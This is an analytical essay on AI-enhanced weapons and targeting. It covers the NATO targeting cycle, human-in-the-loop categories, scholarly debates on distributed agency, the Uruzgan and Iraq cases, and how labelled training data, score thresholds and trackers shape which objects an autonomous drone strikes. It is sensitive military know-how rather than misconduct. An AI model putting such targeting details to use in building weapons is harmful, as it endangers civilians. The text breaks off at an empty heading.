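# How AI-enhanced weapons change the distribution of agency between people and machines in targeting

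## What targeting is and which of its functions machines now perform

Military targeting is the process of finding, selecting and ranking people or objects, and acting against them to achieve a commander's goals. Software now sorts intelligence, suggests targets and helps estimate damage, and in some weapons it picks out the object to strike. Armed forces tend to present these systems as tools that serve human decisions. Some scholars argue instead that AI-enhanced weapons and targeting software shape what people perceive as a target, how they judge it and which standards of judgement come to seem normal. In their view, this creates a form of agency that people and machines share.

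A recent strike shows why it is hard to settle which targeting functions machines perform. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes how the attack is believed to have worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. On the approach, software on a small Nvidia computer selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up before reaching them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

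Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* quotes the city's air defence commander, who told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike." But a person had already decided to send explosives to a gas station in a city. If the account is right, neither the crew nor the software picked out the three people who died.

The account comes from the Ukrainian side, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Investigators found no antenna for a remote operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group gave off radio signals, which is good evidence that nobody was steering them. But a drone can also fly to a fixed point without looking for a target, so to show that software selected the target, the investigators rely on code in the recovered computer that listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed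 from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the photographs came from other wrecks, and the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

### The targeting cycle

The final approach of a weapon is a late stage in a much longer procedure. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the procedure into six phases:

1. The commander turns political direction into objectives and guidance. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the broad sets of targets that forces may consider.
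2. Analysts study the adversary as a group of connected systems and work down to single facilities, people and pieces of equipment. A board with operations, intelligence and legal staff checks each candidate against the commander's aims and the law. Valid targets go on a target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply. Protected objects go on a no-strike list.
3. Specialists work out which lawful means would have the desired effect on each target, and estimate the harm to civilians and their property.
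4. The commander approves a prioritised list, which is also a formal order to subordinate commands to engage.
5. Those commands plan the missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess whether the attack had the desired effect and recommend whether to strike again, which feeds the next round.

Deliberate targeting takes known, validated targets through these phases ahead of time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that arise during current operations, such as a known target that nobody had located in time or an unexpected one for which staff must quickly complete the missing steps. *A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) gives the usual span as 24 to 72 hours for deliberate targeting and 24 hours or less for dynamic targeting. It also quotes a test from Craig Jones, who has written on military lawyers, that classes targeting as deliberate if the pilot hears about the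 target before boarding the aircraft and dynamic if the target appears after take-off.

NATO uses a shorter sequence for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. "Fix" means to identify the object and establish its exact position. In the "target" step, staff settle the remaining restrictions, including the limits on collateral damage, and someone gives final approval.

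Danielsson and Ljungkvist studied targeting in the Iraq war that began in 2003, mostly through "lessons learned" reports. They argue that in practice the phases of the targeting cycle often overlap or run in parallel, and that some checks drop out altogether. They regard the cycle as the military's idealised picture of its own work. A chart that puts a commander's decision in phase 4 is therefore poor evidence that anyone weighed a given strike. They also find people who bend or resist the procedure even in a highly automated process, and they warn against assuming that human agency has vanished.

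### Critical functions and kinds of system

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns a narrow part of the targeting cycle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the laws of war, uses the term "critical functions" for this part. Its contribution to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* lists these functions as selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking an object, and attacking means applying force to it. The focus on critical functions is influential but not settled. Hayir notes in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* that no definition of these weapons has every state's approval.

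It also leaves out a lot. For example, a program that helps analysts build a target list in phase 2 performs no critical function of any weapon, even though aircrews may later strike targets it helped add to the list.

A person operating a remotely piloted weapon chooses the target and controls the attack from a distance, as Russian and Ukrainian crews do when they fly drones by video link. Machine vision may steer the drone for the last stretch of its flight, but Meduza reports that in the systems either side has used at scale, it locks onto a target the operator has already chosen.

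A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train them on data. One current system, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models detect and track vehicles and buildings, while language software searches text for hostile actors and their locations. Users can set rules that trigger an alert or ask questions in plain English. Several of these details are Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Other tools are narrower. In October 2026, Ukraine's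 defence ministry announced software to predict drone attacks and help plan artillery operations, according to Outlook India.

The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Sari (2026) shows that the US Department of Defense uses almost the same wording. Neither definition requires AI. Sari gives the example of Phalanx, a close-in defensive gun for ships that entered service in 1980 and searches for and detects threats by itself. According to Sari, machine learning makes it possible to recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, which will probably lead to autonomous attacks on a wider range of targets in more kinds of places. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be an example of this.

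The user of such a weapon does not know beforehand which person or object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The weapon strikes when sensor data match a target profile, a stored description of what counts as a target. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, still attributes the decision to attack to people. Sensors and algorithms then carry out that decision, and no one evaluates the sensor data before the weapon applies force.

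Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person approves the particular target. This distinction is clear in principle but blurs in use, partly because the same hardware can operate either way. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that crews usually operate loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears, with human approval. The munitions seem capable of attacking without it, though, and she cites reports that Ukrainian forces have let some do so in the final stage of flight. With the interceptors that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026, the operator still selects an incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor can then complete the attack on its own.

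The person's share of the work also varies. Bode separates software that describes a situation from software that predicts what will happen or prescribes what to do. An officer who sees a map of detected vehicles still has to decide which ones matter. If the officer instead gets one recommended target and a few seconds to accept it, the officer still formally makes the decision, but the software has done nearly all the selecting. If the officer approved every recommendation, the results would be hard to tell from those of an autonomous weapon.

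Some difference remains, because an approver can refuse a particular target and a superior can later ask why they did not, whereas the crew of a drone with no antenna has no such chance to refuse. Wood and colleagues keep the categories separate for the further reason that an objection to one type of system often fails when applied to another.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI commonly sort systems by the person's position relative to a decision "loop", and Bode's descriptions are typical. With a human in the loop, an operator must authorise the release of force, either after considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. With a human on the loop, the system can detect and fire on targets by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with a time-limited veto. With a human off, or out of, the loop, no person takes part in or oversees identifying, tracking and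 attacking targets. States have not agreed to treat these as legal categories.

Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in the process but not what the person contributes. Suppose one officer has watched a building for a day with a lawyer at hand, and another sees a marker on a screen with a countdown beside it. Both are in the loop if each must press a button before the weapon fires. Bode draws on legal scholarship to argue that the human in the loop can be ornamental, because rules that require one typically don't account for the person's skills and limits, or for how working with a machine shapes behaviour. She also objects that the labels focus attention on the end of the process. By then other people have prepared the data and designed the software, so some researchers now apply the idea of control to a system's whole life, from development to retirement.

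### Control, judgement and agency

Human control is the ability of people to direct, limit or stop a system's use of force. Many authors call it "meaningful human control". For example, the ICRC proposes limiting how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates, barring its use where civilians are present, and requiring a supervisor who can intervene in time and switch it off.

Targeting judgement is a person's assessment of whether forces may and should attack a particular person or object in its context. Under NATO doctrine, for instance, the commander must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Analysts estimate that harm with an established method, but under the doctrine their estimate is an aid and the commander makes the judgement.

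Even without machines, the standard for such judgements is contested. NATO's text includes a presumption that, in cases of doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, holding that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Anyone asking whether software lowers the human standard therefore has to specify which standard they mean.

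Agency, the capacity to make choices and act on them, is the broadest of these ideas. Bode prefers the term to "control", which suggests a person directing a machine from above, because she thinks people and machines also share the cognitive work to some extent. People disagree about whether a machine can have agency of its own.

A supervisor with five seconds to veto a strike has control, because the weapon will stop if they say so, but has almost no time to exercise judgement. A legal adviser may spend a week judging a target and still have no control over the strike, because the commander decides. As reported, the crew behind the Zaporizhzhia drone exercised agency when they chose the gas station and launched the drone. They may have judged the place beforehand, but after the launch they could neither check what the software had selected nor call the drone back.

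The table applies these distinctions to each stage of the cycle. Its third column lists what software does in some current systems, though not every force has all of these systems.

| Function | What a person did before | What software does now | What choice remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Political leaders and commanders set aims and approved sets of targets | Generates and ranks possible courses of action | What to achieve, and which kinds of target to allow |
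| Finding and developing targets | Analysts searched images, intercepts and reports | Combines data sources, flags objects, sends alerts | Which data and alert rules to use, and which flagged objects to pursue |
| Validating targets | Operations, intelligence and legal staff examined the file | Summarises material and drafts briefings | Whether the target is lawful and serves the aim |
| Choosing means and estimating harm | Specialists matched weapons to targets and estimated damage | Models weapon effects and helps plan fire | Which means to use, and whether the expected harm is excessive |
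| Approving and prioritising | The commander ordered the list and signed it | Ranks options for the commander | Whether to approve, reorder or refuse, if time allows |
| Detecting, identifying and tracking at the time of attack | Crews watched the target directly or through sensors | Recognises and follows objects; in autonomous weapons, also selects among them | With a piloted weapon, which object to attack; with an autonomous one, the target profile, the area and the time of launch |
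| Applying force | A person fired or released the weapon | Guides the weapon to impact; in autonomous weapons, also triggers the attack | A veto if a working link exists; otherwise only whether to launch |
| Assessing the result | Analysts compared the damage with the aim | Detects changes in new images | Whether the attack worked, and whether to strike again |

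## The claim that people and machines form a new kind of agency

Scholars who write about "distributed agency" doubt that when software takes over part of a person's work, the rest stays the same. If a program finds the vehicles, it may change how an officer decides which ones to attack, not only how soon. In their view, nobody can describe the officer's part without also describing the program. Some also say that the officer and the program together form a new agent, which is a much bigger claim and needs different evidence.

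### What makes a technique productive

The word "productive" in this debate goes back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that power doesn't only forbid things but also produces them, including new kinds of people and new knowledge about those people. In one of his examples, eighteenth-century drill instructors broke the handling of a musket into a fixed series of movements, each of which matched a part of the body to a part of the weapon. The immediate purpose was to get men to load and fire together. But the drill also created the trained soldier as a type, someone an army could make out of a peasant, and it gave officers a standard for telling a good recruit from a bad one.

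Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how machines and societies shape each other, extend this idea to artefacts. Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a device can have consequences built into it before anyone uses it for its stated purpose. She takes an example from Lucas Introna, the cash machine, which is designed for customers who can see the screen, read it and remember a code, and so excludes people who can't, even if nobody intended that. Slavina sees decision support in the same way, because developers who choose the training data and an acceptable rate of false alarms have already taken a position on what the world contains and which mistakes matter.

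Calling a weapon productive therefore means that it brings about categories, roles, habits or standards beyond what its users intended. This is a historical claim that can be false, so anyone who makes it has to show that such a change occurred and that the weapon caused it.

Scholars apply the word "productive" to different things. Danielsson and Ljungkvist apply it to targeting, not to any particular weapon, and call targeting "productive of military violence". They mean that choosing targets is part of what gives a force its military power, rather than a way of expressing power it already has. They credit Craig Jones with a similar claim about law, that military lawyers help produce targets as well as restrain attacks. Jutta Weber, whose work they also discuss, comes closer to applying the idea to software. She studied the "disposition matrix", the US government's database of people it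 targets, and found that databases and algorithms were intertwined with human decisions in producing targets.

The clearest example about weapons themselves comes from Maja Zehfuss's critique of precision munitions. In Danielsson and Ljungkvist's account of it, belief in precision led forces to treat enemy fighters hiding in residential areas as acceptable targets, when they would previously have ruled out attacking them. If that is right, a weapon meant to reduce harm to civilians also widened the range of targets that forces considered acceptable. It is hard to say how much the weapon itself contributed, because commanders could have held the same belief about a bomb that usually missed. The example also involves no AI, which counts against the view that AI introduced the effect.

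### Agency as something between people and machines

Bode makes the fullest recent case that AI changes agency in war. She starts with the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's definition of agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act", and adds that agency involves choices that draw on the ability to reason. "Mediated" here means that what people can do depends on their language, training, rank and equipment. For example, an intelligence officer can nominate a target only because the army has lists, boards and forms for doing so. If agency depends on such things, new software can change an officer's agency even though the officer is as clever and as free as before.

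She then turns to actor-network theory, a sociological approach associated with Bruno Latour that traces how people and things together bring about an outcome. Its basic unit is the "actant", which covers "whoever or whatever takes part in the process." A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it. Slavina stresses that the term does not imply personhood. It only commits a researcher to asking what difference each participant, human or not, made by being present. Bode takes from this approach the idea that agency lies in the relations between participants and in what they do together, and that neither the person nor the machine has it alone.

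She contrasts this with the way armed forces usually talk about people and machines. A 2018 British concept note bases the division of labour on what each does best. A US Army official described the aim as a formation "more capable than the sum of either the human or robotic elements". Engineers call lists of these relative strengths MABA–MABA lists ("men are better at–machines are better at"), and the lists have influenced system design since at least the 1970s. A typical one might assign tireless monitoring and fast calculation to the machine, and context and judgement to the person.

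Bode, following the engineering researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objects that these strengths are not fixed. Suppose an army lets software watch a video feed and keeps an analyst for the doubtful cases. The analyst, who used to see hours of ordinary village life, now sees a few odd frames after long waits that dull attention. So the analyst may get worse at judging doubtful cases, the task the list assigned to people. The British note is less crude than this suggests, since it discusses the limits of human attention and proposes that operators vary how much active control they take. Bode acknowledges that the note discusses mental limits but thinks it still assumes that person and machine simply add to each other.

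She proposes a spectrum instead of a list. Practices at one end leave most room for human agency, and those at the other favour machine agency. She places five illustrative practices, P1 to P5, along it. Too much data, too little time and the ambition to fight "at machine speed" push a practice toward the machine end. She treats some of these shifts as worse than others, and letting software nominate targets may worry her more than letting it process data. She suggests that armed forces should map their practices on the spectrum and track them over time, partly because routine use may itself settle what counts as acceptable.

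Bode gives no measure for placing a practice on the spectrum, so two observers could watch the same crew and disagree about whether it belongs at P2 or P4. The two ends also seem to be different kinds of thing. Her human agency includes the ability to reason, while the traits she associates with machine agency include being unable to say "I don't know", attending to details over the big picture and lacking any understanding of the world. Those are mostly failures of reasoning. She herself doubts that there is a separate machine agency at all, given how much human design and labelling goes into these systems. "More machine agency" is probably best read as "less room for human choice", which can be measured, for example by how long an approver has to decide, what they can see besides the recommendation and how often they refuse it.

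Weber had worked on the same problem with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman nearly a decade earlier. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), they argue that automation results from "particular world-making practices" in which people can intervene, and is not an inevitable advance that everyone else merely observes. They trace the idea of machine autonomy back to early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and want the debate to look beyond the single weapon to the arrangements that produce it. They aim to strengthen the case against autonomous weapons, which shows that a relational view of agency can support demands on people rather than weaken them.

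Suchman's *Reconfigurations* (2012) opens with the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's statement that "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world." On that view, agency lies in the relations between people and machines, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it a drone has. Suchman used more ordinary terms when she advised diplomats at a United Nations meeting on these weapons. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), she treats autonomy as self-directed action and asks what awareness of a situation it requires, whether the actor is a person, a machine or a combination of the two. That question has an answer for a given weapon in a given place, whereas Barad's statement does not provide one.

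The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles makes a distinction that actor-network theory does not, between things that interpret information and things that don't. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as the interpretation of information in contexts that connect it with meaning, which does not require consciousness. People, animals and many technical systems qualify, but rocks don't. In her "cognitive assemblages", information passes among such interpreters, and the selections each one makes affect the next. In actor-network theory, a hill that blocks a radar beam is as much an actant as the software that classifies the echo. Hayles would separate the two, which helps in analysing targeting because it distinguishes the links in the chain that interpret information from those that only transmit it. But her definition presupposes that a classifier interprets information, which a critic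 of machine agency would dispute.

### Three claims under one name

*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) says that distributed agency points to "a deep transformation" of the loop in which developers promise to keep a human. This could mean that the loop now leads to different strikes, that the human in it judges differently, or that something other than the human decides. Bode's brief contains all three ideas. She writes that AI changes the outcomes of military decisions, that agency emerges from interaction, and that teams of people and machines "constitute independent systems and therefore new entities". Evidence that AI changes outcomes does not support the claim that these teams are new entities.

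The causal claim is that a machine's output changes which targets forces strike. Researchers could test it by giving matched teams the same intelligence, adding the software's ranking for only some of them, and comparing their target lists. The claim would hold if the lists differed and the differences carried through to the strikes. It would fail if the staff would have chosen the same targets anyway, or if they routinely discarded whatever the software added. Confirming this modest claim would not show anything special about AI, because a new map or a broken radio can also change which targets an army strikes.

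On the relational reading, the capacity to judge belongs to the pair and changes when the pair changes. Judgement can be treated as a rule that turns a file of evidence into a verdict. Software that adds an item to the file changes only the input, whereas the relational claim is that the rule changes too. A test must therefore hold the file fixed. Researchers could ask officers to judge the same raw material with the software switched off, once before they start using it and again six months later. They would need a second group who did the same work without the software, since practice and fatigue also change how people judge. A shift in the first group alone would support the relational claim. If there were no shift, the software would have affected verdicts only by changing the file, and the causal claim would cover that effect.

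A team's mistakes could also be evidence for or against Bode's view that distributed agency cannot be understood by considering people and machines in isolation. If Bode is right, it should be impossible to predict how people and machines will err together from how each errs alone. If such predictions worked well, the idea of a joint capacity would add little.

The strong claim is that the machine, or the human-machine pair, is an agent. The evidence needed to support it depends on how we define an agent. If an agent is anything that affects an outcome, the definition includes guidance software, but also the weather. A stricter definition would require the machine to be able to consider a reason against its own aim and revise that aim. A pair would need a policy that neither member holds separately, that survives when members leave, and that the group can reconsider. Human organisations sometimes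 have such policies. A committee can adopt a position that none of its members would have chosen, and some philosophers count states and companies as agents partly for that reason. An officer and a machine that work together for one shift hardly meet this standard. The case for calling them an agent is weaker if every choice they make traces back to the officer or to a setting that a developer chose.

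Astrid Nordin and Dan Öberg, whom Danielsson and Ljungkvist discuss, go further and argue that the targeting process itself has become the agent, absorbing both the people who run it and the people it targets. This claim is hard to test because almost any strike that goes ahead would fit it.

### A strike in Uruzgan

A 2010 strike in Afghanistan helps distinguish these claims. Because it involved no AI, it is useful for checking how much of the effect depends on AI.

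Danielsson and Ljungkvist quote the geographer Derek Gregory's account of a Predator drone that followed three vehicles down a mountain in Uruzgan province. Its crew, in Nevada, had radio contact with a special forces air controller and an online link to image analysts in Florida. The crew interpreted what they saw as signs of threat. They saw two SUVs and a pick-up truck as a "convoy", adolescents as "military-aged males", and prayer as a mark of the Taliban. After three hours, two helicopters attacked, killing at least 23 people and wounding more than a dozen. The crew recognised the victims as civilians, including women and children, only after the smoke had cleared.

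The causal claim looks plausible here. Without the drone's video and the crew's reports, which made the vehicles look like a threat, there might have been no attack. To be certain, one would have to know what else the troops on the ground had heard and whether they would have called in the helicopters anyway.

The case also gives some support to the relational claim. People in several places, all working from a screen or a radio, together came to judge that these were fighters, and each label probably made the next one easier to accept. The strongest evidence is that the crew later recognised as civilians the people they had spent three hours describing as a threat, which suggests that the hunt had shaped what they saw. This isn't conclusive, because after the attack the crew may have been able to make out people who had been hard to see before. Researchers could test this by showing the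 footage from before the strike to analysts who know nothing about the mission.

This account does not seem to require the strong claim. A person, not the drone, took prayer as a sign of the Taliban and added, "seriously, that's what they do". An investigator can ask that person why. Saying that the network decided gives up that question without providing a better explanation.

If software had put the words "military-aged male" on the screen, the causal story would be much the same, but the crew might have reasoned differently. Nobody would have had to infer that an adolescent was a possible fighter, and a crew member with doubts would have had to argue against a label that was already there. The strong claim would be no better supported, since displaying a label is far from having a reason for it. A defender of a *new* kind of agency therefore has to show that people treat a machine's label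 differently from a colleague's, because the Uruzgan crew produced the wrong categories without a classifier.

### King on organisations

The sociologist Anthony King thinks that both the fears and the hopes about full autonomy are misplaced. His book *AI, Automation, and War* draws on interviews with 123 insiders from the military and technology sectors of the United States, Britain and Israel. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, a review of the book, King finds that AI is not replacing people. He also rejects the idea of human-machine teaming, because it treats systems as the equals of human agents. He sees armed forces using AI as decision support for planning, targeting and cyber operations, mainly to improve their understanding and intelligence. He thinks a lot is changing in the relationship between armed forces and technology companies.

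King's point can be developed into a good argument, because a targeting program does nothing until an organisation has bought it, supplied it with data, assigned people to it and decided what to do with the results. Slavina is sympathetic to actor-network theory, but one of her examples helps King. Two organisations can use the same decision support system quite differently, with a military command stressing speed and a diplomatic agency stressing the chance to contest a result. She notes that actor-network theory can describe both arrangements but has few tools for explaining why they differ. They differ because of what each organisation values. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's economic argument that machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable might also support King.

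Bode agrees with King that AI does not replace military personnel. Both dislike the language of teaming, though for nearly opposite reasons. King thinks it credits the machine with too much, while Bode thinks armed forces use it to describe a neat hierarchy in which people stay on top and the machine stays a tool. They differ mainly over whether a tool that only supports a decision leaves the decision-maker's judgement intact.

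King's interviews are better evidence about how armed forces organise their work than anything in Bode's brief, which relies on policy documents and other scholars' research. They are weaker evidence about judgement, because people often can't tell what has influenced them and insiders have some reason to say that people remain in charge. Interviews also can't show what an analyst would have concluded without the software. And if the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia drone is right, some weapons now choose what to strike themselves, rather than supporting a person who chooses. One such drone wouldn't overturn a finding about what armed forces mostly do, but it would mean the finding doesn't cover every weapon. The *Jacobin* review takes a darker view of the same developments, arguing that corporate software is automating judgement while armed forces keep just enough procedural human control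 to deflect responsibility.

### Agency and reasons

Another criticism concerns the concept of agency. Many philosophers hold that to act is to do something for a reason. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those about which one can ask "why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. A Phalanx gun fires because of radar returns and settings, which are causes, but the captain who switched it on can give a reason, which others can accept, dispute or call criminal.

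Moral agency also requires the ability to understand what one is doing, weigh the reasons for and against it, and act differently as a result. Phalanx can't question the settings that define a threat, and its aims are those of the people who built and operate it.

This view is attractive because people use the idea of an agent to work out whom to instruct, argue with and blame. Calling a weapon an agent either has no effect on those decisions, in which case the label adds little, or it leads people to direct orders, arguments and blame at something that can't respond, and may let the people behind the weapon escape blame. That worry leads to the problem of responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody seems answerable for a harm.

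Defenders of distributed agency have a fair reply to some of this. Bode includes the ability to reason in her account of human agency. She can therefore agree that a machine has no reasons and still make the relational claim that it changes how well people can use theirs. The objection counts only against the strong claim.

It also doesn't permanently rule out machine agents. If an organisation can count as an agent without being conscious, an agent doesn't have to resemble a human being. But to count as an agent, a machine would have to be able to revise its own aims for reasons. Software that prints a justification on request doesn't prove it can do this, because the printed reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. A better test would be to remove the reason and see whether the choice changes.

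### What people did in Iraq in 2003

Danielsson and Ljungkvist accept that agency in modern targeting is diffuse and hard to locate, and conclude that researchers should look harder for it. They worry that scholars who start from the network, and give machines and people equal standing in it, will stop noticing what particular people do.

Their method comes from the philosopher Theodore Schatzki, who studied social practices. A practice in his sense is an organised set of actions, such as cooking or targeting. Four things hold it together:

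- practical know-how, such as the ability to read a video feed
- explicit rules, including doctrine and rules of engagement
- the ends that participants are expected to pursue, which Schatzki calls a "teleoaffective structure"
- wider beliefs that many participants have at least met, such as the belief that precision weapons reduce civilian deaths

Schatzki defines agency as doing something that starts or continues a chain of events. For each such action, Danielsson and Ljungkvist ask whether it sustained the practice of targeting or brought its elements into conflict. The Iraq war is a hard test because its targeting looked so automatic. Forces destroyed some confirmed targets in as little as twelve minutes.

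At the mild end of the typology, people adjust how they work to solve a problem and keep everything running, without upsetting the rules or the aims. For example, the cell that matched aircraft to fixed targets had planned for a 12-hour shift. When the pace of the war overwhelmed it, staff went on call around the clock.

Other improvised fixes kept the process going but undermined its rules. Aircraft were flying hundreds of sorties a day, and pilots struck some targets in support of ground troops without legal review. A senior legal adviser said that nobody would typically wake him for one of these strikes. The assessment teams also fell behind, so staff assumed which targets had been hit from mission reports and the weapons used.

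Danielsson and Ljungkvist call another group of actions "fractious", meaning that the process continued but the people in it were in open conflict. Officers handling urgent targets took over aircraft already on their way to planned targets. Army and air force lawyers disagreed about whether the troops calling for a strike or the pilot had the final say on identifying the target. Some aircrews considered it a failure to return with unused bombs. They "went shopping for missions" and pressed controllers for "dump targets" such as abandoned vehicles, although the operation's stated approach was to choose each target for its effect.

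Finally, some people defied the process and stopped it. Australian forces rechecked every target the Americans proposed to them. On about forty missions, Australian pilots did not consider the target valid, often because of the risk to civilians, and refused to drop their bombs. One squadron leader said each pilot had made that decision between once and half a dozen times.

These examples are good evidence against the view that a fast, rule-bound process leaves nobody any choice. But they come from "lessons learned" reports, which tend to record unusual cases. Danielsson and Ljungkvist describe the typology as illustrative and not exhaustive. They also can't say whether any of these actions permanently changed targeting, because finding out would require a study over time.

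A defender of distributed agency could use much of the same evidence. The legal adviser slept through strikes because the pace of operations, which new technology had helped to raise, left no time to wake him. Staff guessed at the damage because strikes came faster than they could assess them. The technical arrangement therefore affected which choices people made and which they never got to make. Danielsson and Ljungkvist would not deny this, since they follow Schatzki in separating human practices from the material things around them only for analysis, and they allow that things may have agency too.

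The pilots' refusals are harder to reconcile with this claim, because they show individuals overruling the whole arrangement of sensors, target lists and senior commanders. But the pilots could refuse because they were in the aircraft, had their own national rules of engagement and sometimes had the backing of Australian commanders. How much of this agency remains with autonomous weapons depends on where designers and commanders leave someone able to refuse.

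### Words and facts

Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means, and data about strikes could not resolve it. *Machine Agency as Perceived Autonomy* compares two theories that differ on whether a machine can be an agent. In structuration theory, which explains how people reproduce and change the social structures they live in, agents are human by definition. In actor-network theory, a technical artefact can be an actor just as a person can. The paper also cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines an agent as a person who does something, as one who acts on behalf of another, and as something that produces an effect. The Zaporizhzhia drone's software is clearly an agent in the last sense but not in the first.

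The word "autonomy" causes similar trouble. An essay from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues that debates about human and machine autonomy are unproductive when the two sides start from very different premises. It says that machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but questions whether humans are either, since both rely heavily on things outside themselves.

Other parts of the disagreement are factual, and people who disagree about whether to call software an agent could still settle them together. King and Bode, for example, could agree on a test of whether analysts judge the same file differently after months of using a recommendation system. They could also check whether King's description still fits as armed forces field more weapons that choose among objects on their own. The Australian refusals in Iraq amounted to about forty missions. A force could produce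 a comparable figure for its own targeting by recording how often its officers reject the software's proposals and how long they had to decide.

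## How target profiles decide what a weapon will strike

An autonomous weapon has no pilot who can refuse a target, as Australian pilots did in Iraq. People have to decide what counts as a target beforehand, when they build the target profile.

Some target profiles are short enough to write as a rule. Outlook India lists heat, movement, shape and speed among the characteristics that sensors compare with a profile. An engineer might, for example, set a weapon to attack anything that is hotter than its surroundings and moves faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Nobody can list all the patterns of pixels that make a truck look military on camera, so developers supply thousands of example pictures, and the program derives a rule from them. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times report that Meduza summarised, that such a system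 can cope with situations nobody anticipated, but that no one can fully predict what it might do.

### From labelled pictures to a strike

Suppose an army wants a drone to recognise enemy military vehicles. Someone collects pictures, and a labeller draws a box around each vehicle and records what it is. Tanks are easy to label, but pickups are harder because in many wars soldiers and farm workers ride in the same models. If labellers must mark any pickup with several men in the back as military, the finished drone will probably treat farm workers on their way to a field as a target. The labeller will have helped decide what happens to those workers without ever seeing them.

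The pictures used to train a model also affect what the weapon will strike. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, so the models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. The pictures come from the companies' own battlefield operations, social media and military data selected by the authorities. Breaking Defense (2025), summarising the study, reports that Ukraine started from publicly available models and retrained them on data from frontline combat. Footage from the front probably shows many armoured vehicles and very little civilian traffic, so a model trained on it may have little basis for telling an army truck from a civilian van.

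An engineer then trains the model by adjusting it repeatedly until its answers agree with the labels. The engineer decides which categories exist and how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. If "ambulance" isn't a category, the model can't give that answer and may classify an ambulance as a truck.

During flight, the drone's camera sends the software a stream of images. A commander who sends the drone out at dusk, or an operator who flies it high, affects what those images show. The detector marks regions of each image that seem to contain an object. Later steps consider only those regions, so if the detector marks a truck but not the children sitting beside it, they don't take the children into account.

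The software then gives each marked object a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well it fits a category. This score can be badly wrong if read as a probability. Suppose half the vehicles in the training pictures were military, and nine of every ten that scored 0.9 were military. The drone then flies over a district where only one vehicle in 200 is military. There are 199 civilian vehicles for each military one, so the odds that a vehicle scoring 0.9 is military fall from 9:1 to 9:199, or about a 4% chance.

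If the score passes a threshold, a tracker follows the object from one image to the next. Engineers can require several matches in a row before the weapon attacks. This removes momentary errors, but a civilian truck that looks military in one image will probably look military in the next too. The tracker can also switch to another vehicle that passes close to the first.

Then the weapon attacks. If several objects have passed the threshold, it follows a rule for choosing among them, such as attacking the nearest or the one with the highest score. An engineer may have written that rule months earlier. The commander has decided where and when to use the weapon, and an operator has launched it.

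These people all made choices, but none of them chose the particular truck. This is good evidence that software changes which targets forces strike, since different labels would have led to a different strike. It is much weaker evidence that the machine is an agent, because nearly every step traces back to a human decision. The learned rule is a partial exception. When the drone detects a kind of vehicle that appeared in no training picture, its score comes from a pattern that no labeller, engineer or commander stated, and that they might have rejected if they had seen it. No person assessed that vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the machine exercised judgment.

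The profile can also change after testing, so approval of one version does not cover the next. CSIS finds that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Its later study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes Mushtra-E, a Russian product that automates collecting and checking data, retraining the model and redeploying it. Mushtra-E accepts only data from the customer's own aircraft. This protects secrets, but an army that records its past strikes as correct would be training the next model to repeat them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that military institutions built their rules around hardware and never planned for weapons that a software update can make much more capable within a week.

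### Setting the threshold

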